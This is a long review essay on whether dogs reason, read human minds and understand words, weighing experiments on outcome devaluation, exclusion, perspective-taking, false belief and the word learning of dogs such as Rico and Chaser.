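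A better test would set what the dog wants against what its owner wants. For example, a dog could learn that one lever brings its owner out of a box to play, and that another turns off a noise that bothers only the owner, who then stays inside. A dog that wanted only company should always press the first lever. If it pressed the second when its owner sounded distressed and the first when its owner was calm, that would be some evidence that it cared how its owner felt. Researchers would still have to make sure that the dog wasn't just stopping a sound it disliked.

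## Do dogs reason before they act?

A dog that paws open a box containing its owner may expect to find the owner inside, or it may paw at boxes because doing so has been rewarded before. Psychologists call the first a goal-directed action and the second a habit. A goal-directed action depends on what the animal expects the action to bring and how much it wants that result now. A familiar situation triggers a habit regardless of how much the animal currently wants the result. Only a goal-directed action counts as acting for a reason, and it doesn't require the dog to consider alternatives first.

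### Making the reward worth less

The two look alike for as long as the reward stays good. In the 1980s the psychologists Adams and Dickinson began to separate them by outcome devaluation, which means lowering the value of the reward and seeing whether the animal still works for it. In the commonest method, according to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers give rats the food together with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill. A gentler method is to let the animal eat its fill. With a dog, the test might go like this:

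1. The dog learns to press a button for cheese and to pull a rope for chicken.
2. Somewhere else, it eats cheese until it loses interest.
3. It goes back to the button and the rope, but neither delivers any food.

A dog that acts on its expectations should now favour the rope, while a dog that acts from habit should press the button as readily as before. The test needs a second food because a full dog may do less of everything. Food also has to be withheld in the last step, because if the button still delivered cheese, the dog could learn during the test that pressing was no longer worthwhile.

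Rodents often pass the devaluation test. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes of drinking the flavour it delivered than after drinking a different one. *Investigating habits* describes the same pattern in animals that have not practised far beyond the point of learning the task. Long practice tends to turn an action into a habit, so a dog that has sat for biscuits every day for eight years might fail the test even if it once sat in order to get the biscuit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, add that goal-directed actions can look like habits when the researcher hasn't reduced the reward's value enough, as would happen with a Labrador that still wanted cheese after eating a lot of it.

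Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind with dogs. Researchers have switched dogs from a good food to a poorer one partway through a task, with mixed results. In one comparison, shelter dogs worked less for the poorer food, while laboratory dogs and nine of twelve pet dogs worked as before. But these dogs tasted the poorer food as they worked, so a dog that slowed down may only have been reacting to what it had just eaten. The most direct evidence that a dog's action depends on the result it expects is therefore missing, and the case for reasoning depends on other experiments.

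### Popperian animals

Trial and error can be fatal. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out that a creature able to test actions in thought can reject a dangerous one without trying it. Daniel Dennett, another philosopher, called such creatures "Popperian" and contrasted them with "Skinnerian" creatures, named after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, which must try an action to learn whether it works.

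In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber (2026) argues that pet dogs belong in the Popperian group. He distinguishes learning, which links two events that the animal perceives, from thinking, which links a perceived event to an imagined one. Learning usually takes many repetitions, whereas an inference can happen the first time. His evidence is that dogs choose by exclusion, imitate selectively and respond to what people have seen or believe. The last kind of evidence raises separate problems about mind-reading.

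Huber's definition of thinking is broader than Dennett's idea. A dog that sees an empty bowl and concludes that the food is in the other one has linked something it sees to something it doesn't, but it has not compared two actions in its head and rejected one. So dogs could be good at exclusion without being Popperian in Dennett's sense.

### Choosing by exclusion

In Aust, Range and colleagues' *Inferential reasoning by exclusion in pigeons, dogs, and humans* (2008), six dogs learned to choose between photographs on a touchscreen. Four photographs always brought a reward and four never did. The researchers then gave two tests:

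- In the first, a known unrewarded photograph appeared beside a new one. A dog that reasons by exclusion should pick the new one, but so should a dog that likes novelty or merely avoids the bad photograph.
- In the second, the new photograph from the first test appeared beside an even newer one. A dog that likes novelty should now pick the newest, and a dog that only avoids bad photographs should have no preference. A dog that had concluded that the first new photograph was a good one should stay with it.

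Three of the six dogs preferred the new photograph in the first test and stayed with it in the second. Almost all the people did the same, but none of the six pigeons did.

Wallis, Virányi and colleagues (2016), in *Aging effects on discrimination learning, logical reasoning and memory in pet dogs*, repeated the task with clip art and 82 Border collies. To pass the first test, a dog had to pick the new picture at least 22 times out of 32. In the second, each of the 32 trials had two parts. The dog first had to reject a known bad picture in favour of the new one, and soon afterwards had to choose that new picture over a newer one. The pass mark was 13. A dog that guessed on everything would get each two-part trial right a quarter of the time, so:

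- it would pass the first test about 2.5% of the time
- it would pass the second about 3.8% of the time
- it would pass both about once in a thousand attempts

Avoidance and luck are enough to explain why some dogs passed the second test. Three dogs out of six would almost never reach the pass marks by blind guessing. But a dog that always rejected the known bad picture, and then guessed between the other two, would be right on half the two-part trials and would pass the second test 89% of the time. If it rejected the bad picture only 70% of the time, about the minimum for passing the first test, it would still pass the second 31% of the time. Of the 41 dogs that took the second test, seven passed, or 17%, which is lower than both of these rates.

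Unexpectedly, exclusion scores rose with age, although older dogs learned the pictures more slowly, and dogs that had needed more corrections in training scored higher. Wallis and colleagues suggest that the seven dogs were simply more persistent and kept picking the new picture once they had chosen it, while younger dogs noticed that it brought no reward and switched. Persistence could also explain the results of the three dogs in the 2008 study, all of which had needed more training to learn the pictures. Huber co-wrote both studies, but his review cites only the earlier one.

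Dogs do even worse with real containers. In *Inference in wolves and dogs* (Rivas-Blanco, Krause and colleagues, 2025), an experimenter hidden behind a curtain shook cups for 11 dogs. One cup held meat and a few pieces of kibble, which rattled, and the other was empty. The table compares the predictions with the dogs' choices.

| Cup the experimenter shook | A dog that reasons about the noise picks | A dog drawn to movement picks | How often dogs picked the full cup |
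|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup only | Full cup | Full cup | 73% |
| Empty cup only | Full cup | Empty cup | 27% |
| Both, one after the other | Full cup | Either cup | 53% |
| Neither | Either cup | Either cup | 50% |

When only one cup moved, the dogs chose it 73% of the time, whether or not it rattled. When both moved, they chose the one that moved last 60% of the time. Ten wolves did no better than the dogs overall, though they were less drawn to the moving cup.

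The dogs may not have had a fair chance to reason, because nobody had shown them that only full cups rattle. Some African grey parrots that failed a similar test got a demonstration before trying again. Even if a dog had passed, that would not have proved that it had reasoned. *Inferential reasoning abilities in wild-caught bumblebees* explains that an animal can avoid a container it knows to be empty and go to the only other one without thinking that the food must be in one or the other.

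A search among three screens avoids this problem. Suppose a dog knows that a toy is behind one of them and has found nothing behind the first two. It should speed up if it infers that the toy must be behind the third, but slow down if each failure merely weakens its expectation. In 2001 a team led by John Watson found that young children sped up and dogs slowed down. Tsiourti (2023), in a master's thesis, found that dogs also slowed before the last screen, whether they were looking for food or a toy.

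### Copying only when it makes sense

The idea of selective imitation comes from an experiment with 14-month-old children. They watched an adult switch on a light box by touching it with her forehead. If her hands were busy holding a blanket around her, most of the children used their own hands. If her hands were free, they used their foreheads too, as though she had a reason for doing it that way.

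In 2007, Range, Virányi and Huber tested how dogs copy another dog's actions. A trained dog pulled a rod with her paw, although dogs usually prefer to use their mouths. Some dogs watched her do it with a ball in her mouth, and others watched her do it with her mouth free. The dogs that had seen the ball tended to use their mouths, while the others tended to use their paws as she had. The explanation that credits the dogs with the most reasoning is that they worked out that she had used her paw only because her mouth was full. A simpler explanation is that the ball may have distracted them from her paw, so they used their mouths as usual.

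Juliane Kaminski and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2011 and did not find the effect. Huber doesn't mention their result, but he concedes that a dog might be able to copy selectively just by taking in the action, the goal and the obstacle, all of which it can see, without thinking about the demonstrator's reasons.

Other experiments suggest that dogs often learn from a demonstration without copying it. Mersmann (2011) tested dogs on getting round a fence and moving a towel. Watching a demonstrator helped them get round the fence, but they did not favour the end the demonstrator had used, and seeing an object pass the end of the fence helped just as much. A demonstration made no difference in the towel task. The dogs at the fence probably learned that it was useful to go to its end, which does not require understanding what the demonstrator was trying to do.

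Dogs sometimes copy pointless actions. In *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, Mackie and Huber (2024) tested 81 dogs with a bucket they had to open and a box that the caregiver stepped on first for no practical reason. Some dogs still copied the step after they had tried the task and had the chance to learn that the step achieved nothing. They may have enjoyed doing what their caregiver did, so copying is poor evidence that a dog has judged which method is most efficient.

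### Strings, hidden objects and waiting

If dogs routinely tried out actions in their heads, they should be able to tell which of two strings is attached to food. Britta Osthaus, Stephen Lea and Alan Slater tested this in 2005. The dogs learned to pull a string to get a treat from under a barrier, and they succeeded when the string ran straight ahead. When it ran at an angle, they pawed at the point nearest the treat. When two strings crossed, they tended to pull the wrong one. Stefanie Riemer and colleagues reported in 2014 that dogs can follow the connection in some arrangements. Still, dogs seem to rely more on how close the treat is than on how the string connects to it.

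Dogs also have trouble with unseen displacement. In these tests, an experimenter puts a toy in a small container, carries the container behind one of several screens, leaves the toy there and shows the dog the empty container. To find the toy, the dog has to infer that the experimenter left it behind that screen. Emma Collier-Baker and colleagues found in 2004 that dogs succeeded only when the container ended up next to the right screen. The dogs had apparently learned to search near the container.

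Dogs have expectations about things they can't see. *Dogs' ability to follow temporarily invisible moving objects* reports that dogs were surprised when a ball disappeared behind a barrier too thin to hide it. In another experiment, female dogs were surprised when a ball went behind a barrier and came out a different size. A dog may therefore keep track of a hidden ball well but be unable to use that knowledge to plan a search.

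Some failures may come from poor self-control. A Popperian dog has to hold back from its first idea long enough to find something wrong with it, which is hard when food is in view. Wobber (2009) compared dogs with chimpanzees on tasks in which a previously rewarded choice stopped being rewarded. The dogs took longer to suppress what they had learned, whether or not the task involved people, while the chimpanzees did better on the tasks that did involve people.

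Dogs can wait for a better reward. In an experiment by Désirée Brucks and colleagues, dogs could exchange a piece of food for something better after a delay, and they waited more readily for tastier food than for more of the same. A dog that waits may be thinking about the better reward, or it may have been trained since it was a puppy to wait before meals. Self-control also doesn't seem to be a single ability. In 2014, Emily Bray and colleagues gave 30 dogs three tests of self-control, and a dog's performance on one did not predict its performance on the others.

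Poor results at such tasks do not mean that dogs are unusually unintelligent. In *In what sense are dogs special?*, Lea and Osthaus (2018) compared dogs with other carnivorans (the mammalian order that includes cats, bears and hyenas), other social hunters and other domestic animals, and concluded that dog cognition "does not look exceptional". They also warn that later research could overturn any conclusion that a species lacks an ability. A dog may fail to follow a string because it has little experience with strings.

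### How far association can go

It is easy to underestimate associative learning by imagining that it can only attach one response to one signal. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes a model in which value spreads backwards through a whole sequence of actions. When an animal in situation S does B and finds itself in situation S′, it learns from the difference between what it got and what it had come to expect:

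difference = u(S′) + w(S′) − v(S→B)

Here u is the value of the new situation in itself (food, for example, has value in itself), w is the value the animal has learned to give that situation as a step towards something good, and v is the value it has so far learned to attach to doing B in S. Suppose that for Morgan's terrier, Tony, an open garden gate is worth nothing in itself (u = 0), but he has learned that it leads to the street, which makes it worth 8 (w = 8). If he currently values lifting the latch at 2 (v = 2), the difference is 6. With a learning rate of a half, he will value lifting the latch at 5 next time. Eventually he will go straight to the latch, as if he had planned to, without ever picturing the street.

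The model is also consistent with behaviour that looks like disappointment. A negative difference means the animal got less than it expected, and animals may have evolved a tendency to search or become aggressive when that happens.

The best argument for the associative account is that it explains dogs' mistakes as well as their successes. Dogs attracted by movement, nearness or past reward would pick a silent cup that had just moved, or paw at the point nearest to a treat on a string. A dog that reasoned about noise would not make the first mistake, and a dog that understood strings would not make the second.

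But the same model doesn't easily explain outcome devaluation. If a rat has learned to press a lever for a food and then gets ill from that food somewhere else, the model implies that it should value pressing as much as before until it presses and gets the food it now dislikes. Rats with moderate training instead press less straight away. A broader theory can explain this if the rat associates the lever with the food itself, but then the rat is acting on an expectation, which is most of what defenders of animal reasoning wanted to show. We won't know whether dogs do the same until someone tests them.

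Some results with dogs also lack a detailed associative explanation. Most of Lenkei's dogs got off the mat on the first trial in which their own bodies were in the way, before that test had rewarded them for doing so. Their earlier experience with rugs could reasonably account for this, but a detailed explanation would need to include which experiences produce the right choice and a prediction that dogs without them will fail. Dogs' surprise at the thin barrier is harder to explain by reward because they earned nothing by expecting the ball to stay in view, though they might have learned how barriers usually work by watching things.

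None of these results shows that a dog considered one action, rejected it and chose another. The evidence from rats is more direct. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from cells in the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks where an animal is, while rats paused at a fork in a maze. Before the rat moved, the cells' activity represented positions ahead of it, first along one path and then along the other. Nobody seems to have made a comparable recording in a dog that has stopped in front of a fence.

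## Do dogs understand what people see, know and intend?

A dog that wants the sausage on the kitchen table must deal with a person, whose next move depends on what they see, know and intend. Psychologists call the ability to attribute such mental states to others theory of mind. Dogs may be mind-readers, which have some of this ability, or behaviour-readers, which have learned what people tend to do when they stand, look or move in a certain way.

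### Pointing

Researchers usually study pointing with the object-choice task. An experimenter hides food in one of two identical cups and points to the cup with the food, and then the dog chooses a cup. A dog that follows the point may understand that the person is telling it something, or it may have learned that food tends to be near people's hands.

The ManyDogs consortium tried to separate these explanations in a large study published in 2023. Espinosa, Hare and colleagues (2024), in *Data from ManyDogs 1*, describe how 20 research sites in eight countries tested 704 dogs, of which 455 provided complete results. On eight trials the experimenter looked at the dog, called its name and said "look!" before pointing. On eight others the experimenter looked at the floor and cleared their throat. Dogs that treat pointing as a message should follow it more often when someone addresses them first.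 The difference turned out to be very small, according to Lonardo, Berndl and colleagues (2025), in *Is dogs’ tendency to follow human misleading communicative cues influenced...?*

This result fits a learned link between hands and food better than an understanding of messages. But Juliane Kaminski and colleagues had found in 2012 that dogs followed a point more often when the person made eye contact than when she looked at her watch and happened to point the same way. Dogs may also take a point as an order to go somewhere, but *How Dogs Perceive Humans and How Humans Should Treat Their Pet Dogs* cites a study in which dogs ignored points they knew were wrong and followed children's points as readily as adults'.

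Experience with people seems to matter, since shelter dogs do relatively poorly at these tasks (reviewed in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication*). Bhadra (2026) reported a test of free-ranging dogs in India, 309 of which chose one of two bowls. The dogs beat chance when a person pointed and gazed at the same bowl, but not when the person only pointed, only gazed, or pointed at one bowl and gazed at the other.

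These dogs' performance with both cues did not differ significantly from their performance with either one alone, so the study doesn't show that they need both. Suppose that 33 of 50 dogs choose correctly with both cues and 29 of 50 with pointing alone. Only the first result is significantly better than chance, but the difference between the two is too small to show that the second cue helped. Friendlier dogs in the study were more willing to take part and came to the bowls sooner, but there was no evidence that they chose more accurately.

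### Seeing

Dogs notice whether someone is watching. In one experiment, caregivers told their dogs to leave some sausages alone. The dogs stayed lying down longest when the caregiver watched them, and got up sooner when she read a book, watched television, turned her back or left.

A dog could manage this by reacting to a pair of eyes, so Kaminski's team turned off the lights. In a 2013 experiment, 28 dogs had the chance to steal food after an experimenter had forbidden them to take it. One lamp lit the food and another lit the experimenter. Huber and Lonardo (2023), in *Canine perspective-taking*, report how often the dogs stole:

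| | Food lit | Food in the dark |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter lit | 41% | 66% |
| Experimenter in the dark | 60% | 83% |

Lighting the food reduced stealing by 23 to 25 percentage points, as expected if dogs know that people can't see what happens in the dark. But lighting the experimenter also reduced it, by 17 to 19 points, although light on a person doesn't help her see. The dogs may therefore have responded partly to how well they could see her. The time they took to steal is better evidence that they considered what she could see. They hesitated longer over lit food only when she was in the room, and lighting her made no difference.

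If dogs use an egocentric strategy, judging what others can see by what they see themselves, that would explain why they failed a test with tunnels that Juliane Bräuer and colleagues published in the same year. Each of 67 dogs could reach for forbidden food through a transparent tunnel or an opaque one, but while choosing it could not see the experimenter or how its paw would look from the other side of the tunnel. With the experimenter still there, 52% chose the opaque tunnel, compared with 43% when she had left the room. Chimpanzees have passed a similar test. Dogs can hear the noise they make, and when they chose between a noisy approach and a silent one, 87% chose silence if the experimenter was there and 53% if she had left.

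Two other results are harder to explain in this way. In a 2010 study of 20 dogs, those that had to steal from a silent or a noisy container all chose the silent one when the experimenter was looking away, but only 40% did when she was looking at them. Dogs that simply disliked the noise should have avoided it in both cases. In a 2009 study, a person told dogs to fetch while they could see two toys, one of which was behind a transparent barrier. The dogs brought that toy about 73% of the time when it was the only one she could see, and about 52% of the time when she could see both. They also brought it about 62% of the time when she could see neither, so her view doesn't explain all of the preference.

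### Knowing

To understand that someone knows where the food is, a dog has to connect what that person saw earlier with what they can do now. The 2009 study also tested this. The experimenter watched someone put down one toy, then left before the second appeared. The eight dogs brought the toy she knew about on 45% of trials, no better than chance. They may have had no reason to consider what she knew, because any toy would satisfy a command to fetch.

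The guesser-knower task tests whether dogs can tell who knows where food is hidden. An experimenter hides food in one of several containers behind a screen. One person, the Knower, sees where it goes, and another, the Guesser, does not. Each then points to a different container. A dog that understands that seeing leads to knowing should follow the Knower.

In an early version, 14 of 15 dogs followed the Knower on the first trial, but the average over six trials was only 64%. Maginnity and Grace got more consistent results from 16 dogs in 2014. *Dogs demonstrate perspective taking based on geometrical gaze following* (Catala, Mang and colleagues, 2017) repeated two of the 2014 tests with 16 new dogs and added a third. The table shows how often the dogs followed the Knower, where 50% is chance.

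| What the two people did while the food went into a container | Maginnity and Grace | Catala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Both watched, and the "Knower" hid the food | 58% | 56% |
| The Knower hid the food, and the Guesser left the room | 73% | 72% |
| The Knower covered her cheeks, and the Guesser covered her eyes | 64% | Not tested |
| The Knower watched, and the Guesser looked at the ceiling | 62% | Not tested |
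| Both looked down and to the same side, with the hider between them | Not tested | 62% |

In tests where the Guesser left the room, the dogs might have favoured the Knower because she had handled the food or stayed with them. A third person therefore hid the food in the last three tests. The final test also removed the difference in how the two people behaved. Both knelt and looked in the same direction. When they looked left, for example, only the person on the right could see the hider. The dogs could not see the food, so they had to work out from each person's position what she could see. Thirteen of the 16 dogs followed the Knower on the first trial.

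For years this was the best evidence that dogs do more than read behaviour, but later results have weakened it. *Popperian Dogs* reports that the same laboratory repeated the final test with more dogs and with both people staring steadily at a wall. The dogs no longer followed the Knower more often than chance, except in a new version in which the Guesser turned her back to the containers. Huber suspects that the original Knower sometimes followed the hiding with her head and eyes, although Catala and colleagues report that she looked straight to the side. Dogs that took the tests again within a year also behaved inconsistently. The simplest explanation of these results is that dogs trust whoever seemed more attentive when the food was hidden.

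Dogs might also show what they understand by informing someone who doesn't know. In one study, 11 dogs showed their helper where a toy was hidden on about 89% of trials when the helper had not seen it being hidden, and 71% when the helper had. But the dogs may have been more excited when the helper had been away. In another study, a single dog showed its owner where a key was on 75% of trials when he didn't know and 19% when he did, but it could have learned during the test when doing so was rewarded.

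### Intending

Suppose one person accidentally drops a biscuit while giving it to a dog, and another offers one but snatches it back. The dog gets no biscuit from either. If it treats them differently, it may have recognised that only one of them meant to give it the food.

*Dogs distinguish human intentional and unintentional action* (Schünemann, Keller and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of 51 dogs. An experimenter fed each dog through a gap in a transparent partition and then stopped in one of three ways. She pulled the food back and said "ha-ha!", dropped it and said "oops!", or tried to pass it through after a colleague had closed the gap, and said "oh!". The food always ended up on the floor in front of her, and the dog could walk round the partition to get it. The researchers expected dogs to hesitate more before fetching the food if she had meant to keep it.

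The dogs waited longest after teasing. On average, 43% of a dog's total waiting time came after teasing, 32% after clumsiness and 25% when the gap was closed. Some dogs also sat or lay down, mostly after teasing, perhaps to placate the experimenter or because sitting often earns a reward.

The dogs may have understood what the experimenter was trying to do, but as with the guilty look, they may only have been responding to her manner. She knew the purpose of the experiment, and Schünemann and colleagues acknowledge that "ha-ha!" had a slightly more negative tone, which the dogs could have heard as a command. Völter, Lonardo and colleagues (2023), in *Unwilling or unable*, add that dogs often get to eat food that people drop, so a dropped treat might attract them whatever they thought of the person.

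Völter and colleagues ran a stricter version with 48 dogs. The experimenter wore a mask and said nothing, and a fence kept the dogs away from her and the food. This reversed the prediction, because a dog that expected to be fed should now stay where it was. The dogs stayed near the clumsy experimenter longer than near the teasing one. They spent the least time near her when a panel blocked the feeding hole, although she was just as willing to feed them as when she was clumsy. How long they stayed therefore seems to depend on how likely they were to get food, which is only partly a matter of the person's willingness. The dogs sat more and lay down more with the teasing experimenter than in either of the other conditions, which fits the intention account better.

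In a second experiment, 48 more dogs met one woman who teased them and another who clumsily dropped the food, and they again reacted differently to the two. Yet when both women stood still afterwards, only 47% of the dogs that approached either of them went to the clumsy one first. When the women pointed to different bowls, the dogs followed the clumsy one 46% of the time. If the dogs had concluded that only the clumsy woman wanted to feed them, one might have expected them to prefer her. But both women had also fed the dogs properly between the tests, which may have cancelled out any bad impression.

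### Believing

The most demanding of these tests asks whether a dog recognises that someone is wrong. In the standard false-belief task for children, an object moves while someone is out of the room, and the child has to say where that person will look for it. In 2021, Lucrezia Lonardo and colleagues tested 260 dogs with a version that needed no language:

1. The dog saw someone put food in one bucket.
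2. It then saw someone move the food to a second bucket.
3. An informant recommended the first bucket, which was now empty.

For some dogs, the informant was out of the room when the food was moved, so she had a false belief about where it was. For others, she left the room at a different time and saw the move, so she knew that the bucket she recommended was empty. Most dogs in both groups went to the food, but 48% followed the informant's advice when she had a false belief, compared with 29% when she knew the truth.

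The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, because a person who didn't see the food move doesn't know where it is, and a dog that understands this should ignore her suggestion. Guran, Lonardo and Tünte (2023) gave a version of the task to children, who tended to choose the container with the reward when the informant was mistaken. When she had seen the move and still recommended the wrong container, they chose at random, perhaps because they thought she must have a reason. In similar tests, great apes have also behaved in the opposite way to the dogs.

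In the Royal Society's *Are dogs sensitive to human mental states* (2021), Lonardo's team suggests that the dogs may have forgiven an honest mistake but distrusted a person who recommended a bucket she knew was empty. Dogs would then have to understand both what she believed and whether she meant to mislead them, which is more than the test set out to find. The researchers also thought of this explanation after seeing the results.

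A less demanding explanation is that other people's beliefs interfere with a dog's own, which psychologists call an altercentric bias. Children who know a box is empty search it for longer if an experimenter believes there is something in it, and chimpanzees search closer to where a person wrongly believes food is. If dogs have the same bias, a mistaken informant's belief would draw them towards the empty bucket without their thinking about her honesty. The dogs would then resemble children and apes after all, though in a different kind of task.

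Neither explanation easily accounts for the 50 terriers in the study, which behaved more like children and apes and followed the informant more often when she knew the truth. Huber suggests this is because people bred terriers to work independently. That is possible, but it is another explanation proposed after the results were known.

The dogs may also have responded to the informant's behaviour, since she was in the room for the move in one case and out of it in the other. Lonardo and colleagues therefore designed a version that depends on sound. The informant faced the wall, and bells on the lids let her hear someone open the buckets. For one group of dogs, the bells rang when the experimenter moved the food. For another, the experimenter moved it silently, so the informant would still believe that it was in the first bucket. For a third, the move was also silent, but the informant turned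 round and watched it.

With 80 dogs in each group, 50% followed the informant when she had a false belief, 39% when she had heard the move and 38% when she had seen it. The pattern matches the earlier one, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.22). The researchers had planned for a difference of about 19 percentage points and estimate that they would have needed 420 dogs for a good chance of detecting the smaller difference they found. Combining both experiments gives a significant result, but this is weak support because the combined data include the result that needed confirming. The dogs may also have assumed that someone staring at a wall wasn't listening.

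### The behaviour-reading objection

According to the psychologist Cecilia Heyes, a dog can follow the person who faced the food without reasoning that the person saw it and so knows where it is. The dog needs only a rule, such as "go where someone points if they were facing the food". Pet dogs have years to learn such rules. They could learn that people stop them from stealing in lit rooms, that they can often have dropped food, and that someone who was absent when something important happened behaves differently afterwards.

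One form of this objection is that dogs learn the rule during the experiment. Success on a first trial is evidence against that, but dogs could still have learned the rule at home. Making two people behave alike is a stronger control. However, dogs did worse in the careful repeat of the guesser-knower task, and the difference between their responses in the true-belief and false-belief conditions shrank when the informant faced the wall. Both results would be expected if dogs were reading people's behaviour.

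A control with no person present weakens the objection most. In *Canine perspective taking*, Huber, van der Wolf and colleagues (2025) let dogs explore a room in which a woman was chopping carrots behind a curtain. A gap in the curtain made her visible from one food plate but not the other. She also forbade the dogs to take sausage from either plate. During the test she was absent, and a loudspeaker played either chopping sounds or street noise. Of the 36 dogs that heard chopping, 28 went first to the plate from which she had not been visible, compared with 20 of the 37 that heard street noise.

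These dogs had no eyes, posture or movement to read, so they combined a sound with what they remembered from one visit to the room. They weren't just avoiding the noise, because the hidden plate was closer to it. But they may have avoided the place where they had seen the woman, without thinking about what she could see from her table. Huber and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate these explanations. They suggest repeating the test with a sound the dogs have never heard, in case some had come to link chopping with food.

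Heyes proposed the goggles test to separate them. An animal tries on two pairs of goggles that look the same from the outside except for their colour, and learns that it can see through one pair but not the other. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. Nothing in that person's appearance shows whether they can see, so the animal has to draw on its own experience with the goggles.

Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024), in *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, adapted this for 92 dogs by putting a transparent screen in one tunnel and an opaque screen in another. The tunnels differed in colour, and the dogs could not see the screens from where they started. In the first experiment, the dogs remembered which tunnel was which. When they heard the experimenter chopping food on the far side, 23 of 32 went first to the tunnel they could see through. But when she gazed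 through a tunnel towards a bucket, they were no more likely to follow her gaze if the screen was transparent than if it was opaque. In the second experiment, the dogs did not prefer to steal the food that the opaque screen hid from her.

Infants of 18 months have passed a version of this test with blindfolds. Chimpanzees have passed a version that involved stealing, but not one that involved following a gaze. A second team adapted the test for dogs and also found no sign that the dogs used their own experience in this way. The test may be too hard even for a dog that understands seeing, because the dog must also apply what it learned about a strange screen to somebody else. But an animal that only knew how people behave should also fail.

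## Do dogs understand words?

A dog that runs to the door when its owner says "walk" has learned something about the word, but it could have learned the same thing about a whistle. Brandom ties a concept to its inferential links with other concepts, so on his view the dog would also need to know what follows from the word to understand it. In *The Nonlinguistic Mind*, Nelson (2024) gives the example of a child who can reliably tell rabbits from other things but refuses to call them animals. That refusal is a good reason to deny that the child grasps the concept of a rabbit. By this standard, a dog that can fetch a thousand toys by name could still have no concepts.

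Weaker standards for understanding words are easier to test. One is whether a dog treats a name as standing for an object, regardless of what it is told to do with that object. Another is whether it applies a name to new things of the same kind. Neither standard requires the dog to reason from one word to another, but both require more than a fixed response to a sound.

### Rico and the unfamiliar toy

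Rico was a border collie whose owners said he knew the names of more than 200 objects, mostly toys. *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog* (Kaminski, 2004) reports a test of 200 of these objects in sets of ten. An experimenter laid out each set in one room, and the owner, waiting in another, asked Rico to fetch two objects from the set. Rico could not see anyone while he chose, and he fetched the right object 37 times out of 40.

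The experimenter then put a new toy among seven familiar ones, and the owner asked for it by a name Rico had never heard. Rico brought the new toy in seven of ten sessions, whereas guessing would have succeeded about one time in six or seven. In *Popperian Dogs*, Huber counts this as inference by exclusion, like the choices some dogs have made between pictures. Rico might have reasoned that the other toys already had names, so the new name must belong to the new toy.

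The psychologists Markman and Abelev objected that Rico may simply have liked new things. Rico's researchers replied in *A pluralistic account of word learning* (2004), mainly by pointing out that he had first fetched familiar toys on request and left the new one alone. This shows that he didn't always go for the newest toy, but he may still have done so whenever he didn't recognize the name.

### Chaser's thousand names

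In *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents*, Pilley and Reid (2010) tried to answer Rico's critics with another border collie, Chaser. They trained her for four or five hours a day over three years, and she learned the names of 1,022 toys. To pass the test for each name, she had to pick the right toy out of eight, eight times in a row. A dog guessing at random would do this about once in 17 million attempts.

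Every month they also tested her on a random sample of toys, in sets of 20, with the trainer in a different room. She got at least 18 right in each of the 145 sets. They stopped teaching her new names because they could no longer spare the time, and she had shown no sign of slowing down.

One objection to the Rico study was that Rico might have understood "sock" as "fetch the sock", a command rather than a name. Pilley and Reid therefore combined three toys with three commands: pick it up, touch it with your nose, and touch it with your paw. Chaser had never heard any of the nine combinations, but she got each one right the first time and made no mistakes in 14 trials. Guessing would succeed on one trial in nine. The experimenter knelt behind a barrier and praised her whatever she did, and three people scored the video with the sound off before checking their scores against the commands.

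The simplest explanation is that Chaser had a separate habit for each command and each name, and could combine them. Even on this explanation, a name did not stand for any one action. The experiment meets the first of the weaker standards, at least for one exceptionally well-trained dog.

Chaser also learned "ball", "Frisbee" and "toy" as names for groups of objects. In each test, she had to fetch eight members of the group from a room that also held eight other objects. She made no mistakes in any of the three tests, and the chance of doing this by guessing is 1 in 12,870 for each test. "Toy" was the most interesting case because her toys looked much like the household objects that she wasn't allowed to play with. But she had carried every toy in her mouth and had never had the chance to play with the other objects, so she may have fetched whatever she had handled before.

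To check whether Chaser preferred new things, Pilley and Reid put two new toys among eight familiar ones and asked only for the familiar ones. She never brought a new toy in eight such tests. When they used a new name, she brought the new toy all eight times, though at first she stood among the toys until the researchers encouraged her. The control has the same gap as the reply about Rico, because it shows only what Chaser did when she knew the name. A request without a name, such as "bring one", would have shown whether she chose new toys when no name was given.

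### Choosing a toy without learning its name

A dog can pick the right toy by exclusion without learning its name. Suppose Rico brings a new toy and later has to find it among four familiar toys and four that he has never seen. He can reject the familiar toys because he knows their names, and the other four because he has never seen them. That leaves the toy he brought last time, which he can pick without remembering its name.

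*Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier* (Griebel and Oller, 2012) calls this "extended exclusion" and reports tests for it with Bailey, a 12-year-old pet with 117 toys. Bailey correctly fetched 21 of 24 requested toys for her owner and 13 of 16 for two strangers with different accents. After some training, she also passed tests like Rico's with two new toys. But when those two toys were the only ones available, she could not tell which name went with which toy.

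Fugazza's group used the same stricter test with a border collie, Whisky, and a Yorkshire terrier, Vicky Nina. The table gives the results for all five dogs after they had encountered new names by exclusion. A dog that guessed would be right between one time in eight and one time in six in the first test, about one time in four or five in the second if it first ruled out the familiar toys, and half the time in the third.

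| Dog | Chose the new toy on hearing a new name | Found that toy again later | Told two newly named toys apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rico | 7 of 10 | 4 of 6 after ten minutes, 3 of 6 after four weeks | Not tested |
| Chaser | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 immediately, 5 of 8 after ten minutes, 1 of 8 after a day | Not tested |
| Bailey | 2 of 10, then 8 of 11 after training | 6 of 10 after five minutes | 16 of 40 |
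| Whisky | 40 of 40 | Not tested | 8 of 20 |
| Vicky Nina | 21 of 40 | Not tested | 12 of 20 |

No dog in the table has passed the test that would show it had learned a name by exclusion. Rico's result after four weeks, which drew the most attention, is also weak, because a dog guessing among the five unfamiliar toys would do at least as well about 10% of the time.

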